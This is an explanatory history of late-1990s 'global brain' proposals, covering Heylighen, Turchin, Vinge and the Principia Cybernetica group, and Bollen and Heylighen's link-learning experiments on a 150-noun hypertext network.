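# The global brain: proposals around 2000 that superhuman intelligence would arise from the internet

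## What a global brain was supposed to be, and where the idea came from

The global brain is a name for the network of all people on Earth, their computers and the links between them, regarded as a single intelligent system. Versions of the idea go back to the nineteenth century, but work on it peaked between about 1993 and 2002, while the World Wide Web was spreading. During those years a small group of cyberneticists (students of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies), futurists and AI researchers proposed that people and machines, once connected densely enough, would together become more intelligent than any human being. Some expected this to happen by itself, and others wrote software to bring it about.

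Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, wrote in 2000, comes closest to a standard definition. Heylighen describes the global brain as an "emerging intelligent network" that processes information, makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas. No person, organization or computer controls it, and its thinking is spread over all its parts. He chaired the Global Brain Group, a circle of researchers that he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had founded in 1996, but he warned that not everyone in its discussions would agree with his answers.

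The global brain was supposed to be the brain of a superorganism, an organism made of organisms, consisting of human society and its tools, buildings and vehicles. Heylighen describes this superorganism as having a metabolism as well as a nervous system. Industry takes in ores, water and oil, turns them into goods, moves the goods to where people need them, and finally recycles them or excretes them as waste.

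Most of the argument rests on emergence, in which a whole has abilities that none of its parts has alone. The usual example is an ant colony, which finds food efficiently although each ant is dumb. Heylighen uses the same example to answer the fear of a hive mind. If ants never strayed from each other's trails, the colony would starve once the known food ran out. Similarly, he argues, a global brain in which everybody made the same choices would be no smarter than one person, so its members need to differ.

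### Three claims under one name

Writers on the global brain made at least three separate claims, and they did not always say which one they were making.

One claim is that society already thinks collectively. Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, argues that ideas change and pick up contributions as they pass from person to person, so that society "already has a kind of a collective mind" whose thoughts nobody can trace to a single contributor. This doesn't require computers, but Heylighen says that collective thought took decades to reach a new insight without modern technology, and that electronic media cut the time to hours. The claim seems hard to refute by observation, because a sceptic can accept every fact in it and still decline to use the word "mind".

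Another claim is that engineers can make the Web learn and reason. Heylighen regarded the Web of his day as a huge but static associative memory, with pages as concepts and hyperlinks as associations. He and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed rules that would strengthen or weaken links according to use, and programs that would search along the strengthened links for users. This claim can be tested by building the system and seeing whether people find things faster. Success would show that the Web had become more useful, but not that it had a mind.

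The boldest claim is that an autonomous mind with its own goals will arise on the net. Goertzel hoped to build the core of one. Heylighen rejected the idea, at least when asked whether the global brain could escape human control. He wrote in the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ that everyone who takes part controls it, much as the demand of all consumers steers a market, and that it would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. His later answer on consciousness came closer to the idea. He saw no obstacle in principle to giving the Web's algorithms the ability to monitor and improve themselves, and he warned that people would then have to make sure the system did not develop in a way they did not want.

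Heylighen used "global brain" in more than one sense. He distinguished a narrow sense, the algorithms that make the Web intelligent, from a wider sense, the whole human community interacting through the network. The distinction matters because he held that the algorithms can only give advice, which users may ignore, while the community can adopt rules that its members must obey. In the abstract of another paper, *The Global Superorganism*, he used the term for the computer network itself, which could sense, learn, decide and initiate actions. Readers can therefore mistake his reassurances about the community for reassurances about the computer network.

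### From Spencer to the noosphere

The idea's older sources are similarly disordered. The most useful classification is again Heylighen's, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012), which sorts them by guiding metaphor. Organicists treat society as a living thing, encyclopedists want a universal store of knowledge, and emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness to arise.

The oldest source of the idea is organicism, the comparison of society with a living body, which Heylighen traces back to Aristotle. Its leading exponent was the British philosopher Herbert Spencer, whose *Principles of Sociology* appeared between 1876 and 1896. Spencer noted that societies and organisms both grow, become more complex as they grow, have parts that increasingly depend on one another, and outlive the units that compose them. But unlike the later writers, he thought a society could not form an organ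 of feeling and thought, because consciousness is spread among all its members, whereas in an animal it is concentrated in a small part of the body. Heylighen attributes this view to Spencer's lacking the concept of a global information network. That is fair as history, but Spencer's objection concerned where consciousness is located, and connecting people better does not obviously answer it.

Sociologists largely abandoned organicism in the twentieth century, for political reasons as much as scientific ones. The metaphor of society as a body had served to defend the existing order since at least the early Roman republic, when the consul Menenius Agrippa told the rebellious plebeians that the hands should not rise against the other organs. Marxists disliked it because it hides conflict between classes. Advocates of free markets objected that it reduced individuals to cells of a collective.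 Heylighen replies that a more "organic" society would give its members more freedom and variety, a claim at issue in much of the later dispute over the global brain.

The encyclopedists wanted a memory for mankind and had little interest in comparing society to a body. Heylighen traces their idea to the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert. By the end of the nineteenth century there was too much knowledge for any set of volumes, and the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of what is now information science, designed a system of documents joined by links. In 1935 Otlet imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up a chosen passage on a personal screen from an armchair. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia whose large staff would keep its index up to date.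 He expected it to bring peace by giving people a common understanding. Neither man had a clear idea of the technology, and they speculated about filing systems, microfilm and the telephone. Their systems would store knowledge and make it easy to find, but only the people who used and maintained them would do any thinking.

Emergentism contributed the idea that the global brain would have a mind. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution increases complexity and consciousness together, and that both depend on the number of connections between parts. He considered the human brain the most complex and most conscious product of biology so far. He expected the next stage to be the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication around the planet that would draw humanity into a "super-consciousness". The Vatican suppressed these views, and his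 major works came out only after his death in 1955. Later writers kept his scheme but dropped most of the theology. One of them, Peter Russell, coined the phrase "global brain" in the early 1980s.

Of the three claims, Spencer supports a modest version of the one that society is a system with a life of its own. The ideas of Otlet and Wells lead towards the engineering work on the Web, and Teilhard's lead towards the expectation that connection alone will produce a mind. A paper in an information science journal applied that expectation to the internet.

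### The ten-billion argument

In the FAQ, Heylighen names Gottfried Mayer-Kress and the French futurist Joël de Rosnay as perhaps the first to connect the global brain with the internet. Mayer-Kress, a physicist who studied chaos and complex systems, wrote an early journal paper on the idea with Cathleen Barczys, *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995). It defines the global brain as a network of people and computers from which higher levels of information processing can emerge. It counts the computers as active processors alongside the people, whereas Russell had treated them like telephone lines.

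They expected emergence partly because of a numerical argument they took from Russell. In evolution, new levels of organization seem to have appeared when a system reached roughly ten billion tightly but flexibly coupled units. A simple cell has about that many atoms, and the human cortex, the part of the brain responsible for perception and thinking, has about that many nerve cells. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so if the rule holds, humanity was within a factor of two of the threshold and growing.

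Mayer-Kress and Barczys compare a user at a workstation to the body of a nerve cell, cables and satellite links to its fibres, and a packet of data to a signal passing between two cells. From this they predict that groups of users, such as people with personal ties to a region in crisis, will become active together when news reaches them, as cells that have learned a stimulus fire together. They also expect brief periods of synchronized activity across the network, because the brain seems to combine scattered features into one perception through short bursts of common rhythm. They compare dreaming to computer simulations, which would weed out bad models of the world as dreams may weed out useless memories.

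They also used the Unix command "ping", which times the round trip of a packet, and measured about 70 milliseconds between Urbana and Berkeley, 300 to a site in Germany and 500 to one in Japan. They estimated that the speed of light imposes a minimum of about 150 milliseconds for the whole globe, and they expected the network to approach it. Delays would then be comparable to those in the brain, and the location of data or programs would no longer matter. They were less optimistic about what the network would carry. organism.earth's *Gottfried Mayer-Kress*, a biographical page, quotes their warning that users would need protection against "planted fake news and data".

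The numerical argument is weak. In a preprint of his history, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen dismisses it as a coarse analogy and objects that the human brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, ten times the number in the argument. That correction is partly mistaken, because Mayer-Kress and Barczys counted only the cortex. His stronger objection is that a count of units does not explain how or why a new level of organization would form. Mayer-Kress and Barczys partly concede this by adding that the connections must be "the right kind" and the network active enough, but they do not say what kind or how active. Without those details, if no global brain emerged, nobody could tell whether the theory was wrong or the network was too small.

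The internet was still small. The Web had existed only since 1991, when Tim Berners-Lee combined a simple format for linked documents with a universal scheme of addresses for finding them on any connected computer. Between the beginning of 1995 and the beginning of 2001, the internet grew from roughly five million hosts (connected computers with their own addresses) to over a hundred million, and from tens of millions of users to around half a billion. Such fast growth helps explain why people expected a change in kind and not only in size. But half a billion users were less than a tenth of humanity and about a twentieth of the ten billion that the argument calls for.

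### Vinge's list, and the choice between amplifying people and building machines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, was outside this circle but had already listed networks among the possible sources of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would create minds greater than human within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. By "the Singularity" he meant the point at which such minds take over driving progress and human models of the future stop working. He presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio co-sponsored by NASA.

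Vinge lists four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks, together with their users
- links between person and computer so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge writes that networks "(and their associated users) may 'wake up' as a superhumanly intelligent entity". This wording appears both on his own site and in the NASA proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). Another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, has the plural "entities", which leaves room for several such minds. All three versions include the users in what wakes up, and all present the waking only as a possibility. Vinge gives no mechanism for it, remarking only that this route, like the two that involve computers directly, depends largely on better hardware.

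He said more about networks in discussing intelligence amplification, the use of machines to make people and groups more intelligent rather than to build an independent intelligence. He argued that whenever people get better at finding and sharing information, they become in some sense more intelligent than nature made them. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, software that would let a working group function as a "combination organism", and the use of the internet as a joint tool of humans and machines. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. As evidence he offered Usenet, an online discussion system whose "group mind" of helpful strangers kept system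 administrators from being overwhelmed by the complexity of their machines.

Vinge thought amplification a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. Heylighen makes a similar case in the FAQ, where he counts global brain research as amplification. He writes that AI researchers try to create an independently intelligent system and get stuck supplying it with knowledge, while global brain researchers start from the knowledge already in documents and people's heads. Both arguments show at most that amplification starts ahead. A machine that could not draw on human judgement at every step might still overtake amplified human intelligence.

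Heylighen and Vinge disagreed about safety. Heylighen thought warnings that artificial creatures might replace humanity were groundless from the global brain perspective, because the network is there to augment people and control "will always remain in human hands". Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, but he ended up sure only that it gave people more options. A colleague who read his draft pointed out that amplified individuals would make a sinister elite. Humans also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. Vinge had doubts about the network too, writing that even an internet that wakes up along with all mankind "can be viewed as a nightmare".

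## Turchin's evolutionary theory and the Principia Cybernetica group

The ten-billion argument does not explain how a new level of organization forms. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, had offered an explanation almost twenty years earlier, and Heylighen and his colleagues based their expectation of a higher intelligence mainly on his explanation. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) tried to describe everything from the first living cells to modern science and industry with one concept, the metasystem transition.

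### From reflex to culture

In a metasystem transition, many systems of the same kind become parts of a larger system that organizes and controls them. For example, many copies of a cell first live side by side, and then a new level of control forms over them, so that they act together. The controlled units then multiply and specialize. Turchin called this last stage the branching growth of the penultimate level, because the units now stand one level below the top. Principia Cybernetica Web (1996) gives the example of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Once sequences of nucleotides coded for proteins, the molecules grew to many thousands of letters. Multicellular organisms likewise grew to the size of present-day animals. The entry says the same holds for human society but gives no argument for this.

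Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected growing numbers of people to bring about the new level, whereas in Turchin's scheme control comes first and the numbers grow afterward. If Turchin was right, a world population approaching ten billion is not a sign that a new level is about to emerge.

Turchin used "control" to mean roughly what a thermostat does. He gave the example of an animal that prefers water at 16 degrees Celsius. Its nerves fire at a particular frequency at that temperature, and it swims about until they fire at that frequency. He thought evolution worked by trial and error, without a goal, and supposed that systems under common control would outcompete the same systems without it.

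Turchin and Joslyn (1993), the second of them the American systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, summarize the path from simple animals to people as a ladder on which each ability controls the one below it:

- movement, the control of position
- the simple reflex, in which a stimulus sets off a movement
- the complex reflex, which combines several stimuli and responses into coordinated but rigid behaviour
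- association, in which experience changes the reflexes, as when a dog learns that a bell means food
- human thinking, in which people make new associations without first having the experience
- culture, which controls how people think

An animal's reflexes and associations belong to one body, but culture takes many people, and Turchin called the whole they form a "super-being". In the chapter *From Step to Step* he renamed it "culture", meaning both its physical body of tools and machines and the way it functions. Principia Cybernetica Web compares language to a nervous system because language carries messages between people and lets them build models of the world.

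Turchin explained technical progress by what he called the stairway effect. A child who has grown tall enough to climb the first step of a giant stairway can climb all the others. Similarly, people who could make one tool could make another to improve it, and so on up to modern industry. He compared industrial materials to living tissue, engines to muscles, and automatic control to nerves.

In Turchin's theory, science was the brain of the super-being. In the book's last chapter, also titled *The Phenomenon of Science*, he put the growth rates of population, production and science in the ratio 1:2:4, and compared this to a body whose muscles grow faster than its total mass and whose brain grows faster still. Between 0.5 and 1 percent of people in developed countries worked in science. He thought the share would probably never exceed 25 percent, noting that the human brain is also a small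 part of the body by weight. He saw computers as assistants in science. Scientific journals had published about six million articles and were adding half a million a year, more than scientists could read. Turchin wanted a fully formal scientific language so that machines could store and select the results and eventually set up experiments themselves.

In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) went further, predicting that humanity would integrate in two directions, which the text on Principia Cybernetica Web calls width and depth. In width, existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government. In depth, individuals would connect their nervous systems directly and become "human super-beings", which would also let them escape death. *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, an entry the editors marked as unfinished, describes brain-computer hybrids that would survive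 through their organization, whatever happened to the biological material.

Turchin warned that a vulgar version of the comparison between society and a controlled organism could lead to a totalitarian state of the fascist type, but he argued that a theory can be true even if people can misuse it. He also regarded every creative act as a metasystem transition, so by his theory a society that suppressed creativity would stop evolving. He had experience of totalitarian rule. He signed letters of protest in 1968, defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973 and lost his job in 1974. Loren Graham of Columbia University, who tells this story in the book's foreword, adds that a leading Soviet publisher had accepted the manuscript and dropped it only because of Turchin's other activities.

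Heylighen and Joslyn (1995), in *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions*, claimed that the theory could help people anticipate the next level of organization. This is doubtful because the concept is so broad. Turchin thought it highly probable that every qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition somewhere in a system, and he counted spears with stone points, farming, metalworking, steam engines and automation among these transitions. Under this definition another transition is very likely, but the theory gives little indication of what it will be. The forecast of a super-being therefore depends on an analogy between cells joining into an animal and people joining into something larger.

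### Why people are harder to join than cells

The best argument against that comparison came from inside the group, in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995) by Heylighen and Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on cultural evolution. The paper appeared in a special journal issue on Turchin's theory, edited by Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin himself. Heylighen and Campbell quote a passage from 1981 in which Turchin considered it probable that people would physically integrate and merge their souls into an "Over-Soul", a word he took from Emerson. They found this view of society too strong, but they also rejected the opposite view, that no control exists above the individual.

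They accept that a coordinated group can do better than an uncoordinated one, but its members keep competing with each other, which makes coordination difficult. Suppose one member raises its own fitness, its likelihood of surviving and reproducing, by A, and this changes another member's fitness by ΔF. The pair's total fitness then rises by A + ΔF, while the first member's lead over the second grows by A − ΔF. If A is 1, a cooperative move that gives the other member 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total but only 0.5 to the lead. A move that lowers the other member's fitness by 1.5 reduces the total by 0.5 but adds 2.5 to the lead. Competition between individuals favors the harmful move because it rewards the larger lead.

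When a tree in a forest grows taller, it takes light from its neighbours, which must then grow taller too. In the end all of them get about as much light as before, but they have used resources to grow trunks that the wind can knock over more easily.

Selection between whole groups could in principle correct this by eliminating groups whose members harm each other, but Heylighen and Campbell argue that it usually works too slowly. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the group. If each of ten members can behave in two ways, the group has 1,024 arrangements to try. Even a group that finds a good arrangement will eventually produce free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it, like passengers who use public transport without paying. Because the free riders do better than the cooperators, cooperation erodes.

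Bodies and ant colonies largely escape competition among their members because the members share a control that they cannot change independently. The cells of an animal carry the same genes, and only the germ cells pass them on to the next generation. Worker ants are sterile, so a worker that rebels has no offspring to inherit the behavior. Few lineages have evolved such shared control. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss, who counted 23 groups of protists (mostly single-celled organisms), of which 17 have multicellular members. Only three, the plants, the fungi and the animals, developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. Some competition remains even in insect colonies, since workers that had been sterile start competing to reproduce when a beehive loses its queen.

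Competition between parts is hardly a problem at the lower levels of Turchin's hierarchy. Muscles and neurons belong to one animal and depend on it, so they have little to gain by competing when a new level of control forms over them. People are independent, want much the same things and have children of their own, so they have more to gain by competing. The move from reflex to thought therefore gives little reason to expect a move from people to a super-being, which seems to me the weakest point in Turchin's theory.

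Humans cooperate on a scale that only social insects match, which Heylighen and Campbell attribute to culture. People tend to adopt the beliefs of the majority around them. This makes the members of a group alike and so gives them a shared control, but it also sharpens the differences between groups, and groups with strong internal solidarity are often hostile to outsiders. Beliefs drift apart as they spread, so larger societies need law and markets as well as moral restraint and neighbours who watch each other. These controls often conflict. Selection could favour the better organized among rival cities or nations, but the world as a whole has no rivals, so Heylighen and Campbell were sceptical of Turchin's world government.

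Heylighen and Campbell also describe laboratory experiments in which groups of five people each held a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand they could make together. Groups in which everyone communicated through one central person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. Groups in which everyone could talk to everyone came second, and with practice they gradually moved towards using a central person. Heylighen and Campbell do not claim that the task was representative, and a group of five is very different from the internet, but the result counts against assuming that more links always make a group smarter. They add that whoever occupies the centre has the greatest opportunity to exploit it.

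They hoped that electronic networks such as the Web could spread a beneficial belief around the globe with little distortion and perhaps start worldwide cooperation. They thought nobody could predict whether this would happen, and they expected major conflicts on the way. The hope is also hard to reconcile with their own account of how groups form. If people prefer to talk to those who already agree with them, a network that copies messages perfectly will help rival groups spread their beliefs just as much as it helps humanity cooperate.

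This objection applies much more strongly to the idea of a superorganism than to the idea of a more intelligent Web, because people can use a better search tool without giving up their separate interests. Heylighen himself later complained in *The Global Superorganism* that revivals of the organism idea, including Turchin's, had mostly offered metaphors without analysing the mechanisms.

### The project, the website and the mailing list

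Joslyn reviewed *The Phenomenon of Science* and its sequel in 1986. In 1989 he and Turchin, who by then lived in the United States, started the Principia Cybernetica Project. Heylighen joined a year later, although a Lifeboat Foundation page lists him as one of the 1989 founders. The project aimed to build a philosophy from cybernetics and the theory of evolution, working collectively by computer.

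*The Principia Cybernetica Project* (Goertzel, 2000) traces the name to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead applied mathematical methods to the foundations of mathematics. The three similarly wanted to apply cybernetic methods to the foundations of cybernetics. In 1991 they proposed to work through hypertext, e-mail lists and file servers, a radical idea for philosophers at the time. They opened their website, Principia Cybernetica Web, in 1993. In *Principia Cybernetica Information Server*, Heylighen (1994) announced it to scholars in the humanities as an attempt to tackle "age-old philosophical questions" with recent theories and technology.

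Turchin supplied Principia Cybernetica's philosophy and first entries. Joslyn, who moved from NASA to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1996, was more practical, and Heylighen maintained the site. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Editorial Board* lists Johan Bollen and Alex Riegler as assistants. According to Goertzel, Turchin expected little from averaging everybody's opinions and wanted knowledge to advance by making vague concepts formal. Heylighen and Joslyn were more comfortable with the disorder of the internet, and Heylighen and Bollen's plan for a learning Web reflects this approach. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen describes the plan as building on Turchin's theory.

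Goertzel admired the project and wrote that its site was popular, but he said it had not revived cybernetic philosophy and that its ideas were basically the ones it had started with. He thought the main exception was the global brain, which the group had worked out much more fully than it had a decade earlier. On his home page, *Francis Heylighen*, Heylighen (2019) described the project as "essentially dormant" after Turchin's death.

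The Global Brain Group grew out of this circle in 1996. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Sample Issue of 2-monthly PCP-news* (1996) dates the group's page to 4 October and reports in November that discussion had begun on superorganisms and the networks that act as their nervous systems. Heylighen and Goertzel are credited earlier as joint founders, although *Francis Heylighen*, a profile on Goertzel's own website, credits Heylighen with setting up the group.

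According to the profile, the e-mail list first admitted only scientists who had published serious articles on the global brain. About ten people qualified, and they wrote little. The group later admitted others whom the original members approved, but the list stayed fairly quiet. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Subscription to the Global Brain mailing list* (1997) asks applicants to write at least half a page about their ideas. Heylighen decided on the applications, and the list circulated each successful one to introduce the new member. The list worked as a small seminar, with very little of the mass participation that its members were theorizing about.

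In November 1999, for example, one member, Leor Gruendlinger, worried about losing his autonomy and asked whether people might give it up in stages, as ants remain free to move but serve the colony. Steve Wishnevsky replied that minds larger and longer-lived than ours had existed for thousands of years as churches, bureaucracies and empires. Goertzel objected that a bureaucracy is much less intensely conscious than a human being. He saw the open question as whether the network would become an odd new social institution or something that changed human minds. The group had no experiment that could settle the dispute, since its members disagreed about what counts as a mind.

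### How *New Scientist* presented the group

The British magazine *New Scientist* brought the idea to a wide public on 24 June 2000 with the article *Global brain* (Brooks, 2000). It opens with an invented e-mail in which the global brain orders the reader to supply 4,000 words on mind control within seven days or lose credit and internet access. The journalist Michael Brooks based the threat on Heylighen's suggestion that people who refused to share their knowledge might be disconnected or have their access restricted. Heylighen told him that the data and the algorithms were ready, and that the whole Web might organize itself within five years if those who ran the internet agreed on common protocols.

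Brooks found that the researchers disagreed. Heylighen and Norman Johnson, who led a project on "symbiotic intelligence" at Los Alamos, expected people to benefit and keep their individuality. Goertzel thought humans would be a secondary and perhaps dispensable part of the organism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was outside the group, warned that people already depended on a network whose behaviour experts could not fully understand. Joslyn wanted scientists to learn how such systems behave and then build limits around them.

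Johnson provided the most concrete evidence in the article. His team sent simulated individuals through a maze, which took them 34 steps on average to escape. The computer combined the choices of a hundred of them into a map, and the next generation, using the map to weight its own choices, needed only 12. Johnson compared this with ants following scent trails. The simulation shows that a crowd can leave useful information for those who follow. But every simulated individual had the same goal of getting out, so the simulation doesn't address the conflicts of interest that Heylighen and Campbell had described.

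Brooks also made the technology sound more advanced than it was. He described Principia Cybernetica Web as a server that already rebuilt its own links, but Goertzel wrote three months later that Heylighen and Bollen had not yet put their experiments into use on the site. Brooks claimed that it was hard to find a researcher who thought a global brain was impossible, but most of the researchers he quoted were working on one.

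On 30 June the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied sceptically to a correspondent who had sent him the article. In *Re: Interesting links*, Harnad (2000) asked whether anything in the internet would feel a pinch. If not, he wrote, the internet was "brainlike" in certain respects and the rest was analogy. This test concerns feeling, so it applies to the waking, demanding creature in Brooks's opening but not to the narrower claim that the network could solve problems. *Man will be only a marginal component*, a later article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, repeated Heylighen's prediction from the interview and compared the global brain to an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the network comes to life and behaves like a small child.

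## Heylighen and Bollen's plan for a Web that learns from its users

It is possible to test whether a network learns from its users without agreeing on what counts as a mind. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that no proposal he had read explained precisely how the emerging network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. He worked on these mechanisms with Johan Bollen, who joined him in 1994, according to a later paper by Heylighen. Bollen had trained in experimental psychology, according to his old home page, *Johan Bollen*.

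In *Adaptive hypertext network*, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web from March 1994, Heylighen and Bollen proposed to begin with a test network of 100 to 200 English nouns. If that worked, they would try a network of real texts, and finally the project's own website. They reported the noun experiments in the most detail.

### Four stages, from memory to new concepts

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, turned the comparison between network and brain into a model. They took the order of its stages from Turchin's ladder, on which association follows the reflexes and thinking follows association. They thought the computer network had reached the level of a rudimentary brain and was about to climb further:

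- As an associative memory, the network stores pages and connects related ones. The Web of 1996 already did this.
- A learning network changes its own links according to how people use them.
- A thinking network combines pages that nobody has linked, in order to answer a question.
- A network with metarationality forms new concepts and rules, and so changes its own way of thinking.

This memory already spanned the world, since a page could link to another on a different continent. But only people could improve it. Authors added links to pages they had found and judged worthwhile, and no author could survey millions of documents. Heylighen and Bollen called the result "mostly labyrinthine". They proposed that the Web improve its links automatically, based on the paths its readers took.

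### Three rules for strengthening links

The starting point was a rule of learning from the psychologist Donald Hebb. If two nerve cells are active at nearly the same time, the connection between them grows stronger. Bollen and Heylighen treated a page as active when a user opened it, and gave every link a numerical strength. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996), Bollen and Heylighen describe three rules that add to these strengths as people browse:

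- **Frequency:** when a user goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when a user goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** when a user goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a user goes from "cat" to "dog" and from there to "garden". The rules give out five bonuses:

| The user's move | Link that gains | Rule | Bonus |
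|---|---|---|---|
| cat to dog | cat → dog | frequency | +1 |
| cat to dog | dog → cat | symmetry | +0.3 |
| dog to garden | dog → garden | frequency | +1 |
| dog to garden | garden → dog | symmetry | +0.3 |
| cat to dog to garden | cat → garden | transitivity | +0.5 |

The user never chose a link from "cat" to "garden", but that link now has a strength of at least 0.5. All links started with random strengths below 0.1, so "garden" moves up to second place, behind "dog", on the list that the next visitor to "cat" sees. If this visitor picks "garden", the frequency rule adds 1 to its strength and it overtakes "dog". If nobody picks it, it moves down the list as other links gain strength.

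Bollen and Heylighen saw this as evolution by variation and selection. Transitivity and symmetry generate new links, and users' choices determine which ones last. Some will be bad, as when a path from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" links cats with cheese. Bollen and Heylighen called the values 0.5 and 0.3 largely arbitrary and did not consider them critical.

Symmetry and transitivity together can also produce links that neither could produce alone. For example, if many users go from "father" to "family" and many others from "mother" to "family", symmetry gradually builds a link from "family" back to "mother". Once somebody goes from "father" to "family" and on to "mother", transitivity connects "father" with "mother".

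The 1994 proposal included two further rules that the experiments did not use. One would delete weak links, and the other would occasionally add a random link to keep the network from getting stuck in a poor arrangement.

### The noun experiments of 1995

Bollen and Heylighen's network consisted of the 150 most frequent nouns in the LOB corpus, a standard collection of English texts. *Finding words through spreading activation* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1998) gives the full list, which includes "committee", "tax" and "commonwealth". It does not include "dog", "garden" or "cat", although Bollen and Heylighen used the cat as an illustration.

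A visitor landed on a random noun and saw the ten words it linked to most strongly, strongest first. The visitor chose the most closely related word, went to that word's page and chose again. A "More words" link brought up the next ten. A single program on one server held all the link strengths and updated them after each click. Bollen and Heylighen advertised the experiment in newsgroups and on mailing lists and ran it twice, three months apart. The first run used frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry.

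They then reopened the network to visitors in 1996. The instructions in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* told people to be sensible and to choose words with a "clear and intuitive" association. This made the task much cleaner than ordinary browsing, in which people click on links because they are bored, misled by a title or looking to buy something. Few of those clicks are judgements about how closely two ideas are related.

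It isn't clear how many people took part. The abstract gives "several thousands of participants", but the text gives over 600 for each run and some 1,200 in total. The lower figures are estimates. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* (1998), Bollen and Heylighen explain that they counted requests to the server, found about ten selections per session in samples of its logs, and assumed that most people came only once. This gave them about 600 participants per run. But they also report only 4,600 requests for the first run, which at ten per session would make about 460 participants.

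The network became orderly quickly. At the start of the second run, the top links from "mind" were "table", "order" and "figure". After 600 selections across the whole network they were "thought", "idea" and "research", and after 4,200 they were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". Bollen and Heylighen judged both networks fairly well organized after only 2,500 selections, although 150 words allow 22,500 possible links. In *Mining Associative Meanings from the Web*, Heylighen (2001) estimated that the second network took about half as long as the first to reach similar quality.

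Much of this speed came from the order of the lists. People prefer what they read first, and only about one in four asked for more words, so a link that rose in the list attracted more clicks and rose further. This feedback could have merely amplified the network's random starting values or the tastes of its first few visitors. Bollen and Heylighen offered two pieces of evidence that it had not. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second network received their first bonuses from symmetry or transitivity, before users began choosing them. The two runs also produced clusters that overlapped by 76%, although they had different random starting values and different visitors.

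They warned that the overlap was not conclusive, and a later measure looks weaker. In 1998 Bollen and Heylighen compared the two final networks link by link and found a correlation of 0.58. This is usually taken to mean that differences in link strength in one network account for only about a third of the differences in the other. Some of the mismatch comes from the lack of a symmetry rule in the first run, since the correlation rose to 0.63 when they later added symmetric links to that network. The broad groups of words were therefore more reproducible than the individual links.

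### What the network learned, and where it got stuck

Bollen and Heylighen found those groups by looking for sets of words with many strong links among them. They found nine clusters in the second network and named them Time, Space, Movement, Control, Cognition, Intimacy, Vitality, Society and Office. Time, for example, contains "century", "week" and "evening", and Control contains "authority", "power" and "influence". The learning rules work on one path at a time, so they use no information about categories.

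The clusters are less tidy than Bollen and Heylighen suggested when they wrote that, with rare exceptions, every word seemed to be in the right class. The Intimacy cluster contains "mother", "love" and "bed", but also "music", "church" and "figure". The nine lists contain only 83 of the 150 nouns, leaving out "money", "water" and "government". Cognition is the largest cluster, with 29 words, including "theory", "doubt" and "research". Bollen and Heylighen suspected that the corpus leaned towards intellectual subjects.

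The experiments also revealed a fault that they called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, whose paths then strengthened those links. In the first run, visitors started at random places, but almost all of them soon ended up in one cluster of closely connected words. Words outside the cluster got few visits, so their links changed little. Symmetry reduced the problem in the second run, because each strong link into the cluster now created a weaker link out of it.

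A network that learns from its users' clicks learns most about whatever they already visit most. In the 150-word network, users started at random words, so every word got at least some visitors. Web users don't start at random pages, so an obscure page might never get enough clicks for the learning rules to work.

### Did the links match what people think?

Although the results were stable, Bollen admitted in a preliminary report, *Adaptive Hypertext Networks That Learn The Common Semantics Of Their Users*, that he was not yet sure the networks represented "something 'real'". To find out, he needed users whose associations he already knew.

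Bollen and Heylighen replaced the human visitors with a program. Their *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web* (1997) describes an artificial browser with a fixed map of how strongly each word is related to every other. Their 1998 paper adds that the browser looked for a target word and, at each page, chose the available link that its map associated most strongly with the target. It trained 20 separate networks for 3,000 selections each. The finished networks had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, which Bollen and Heylighen took as a measure of reliability, and 0.82 with the browser's map, which they took as a measure of validity.

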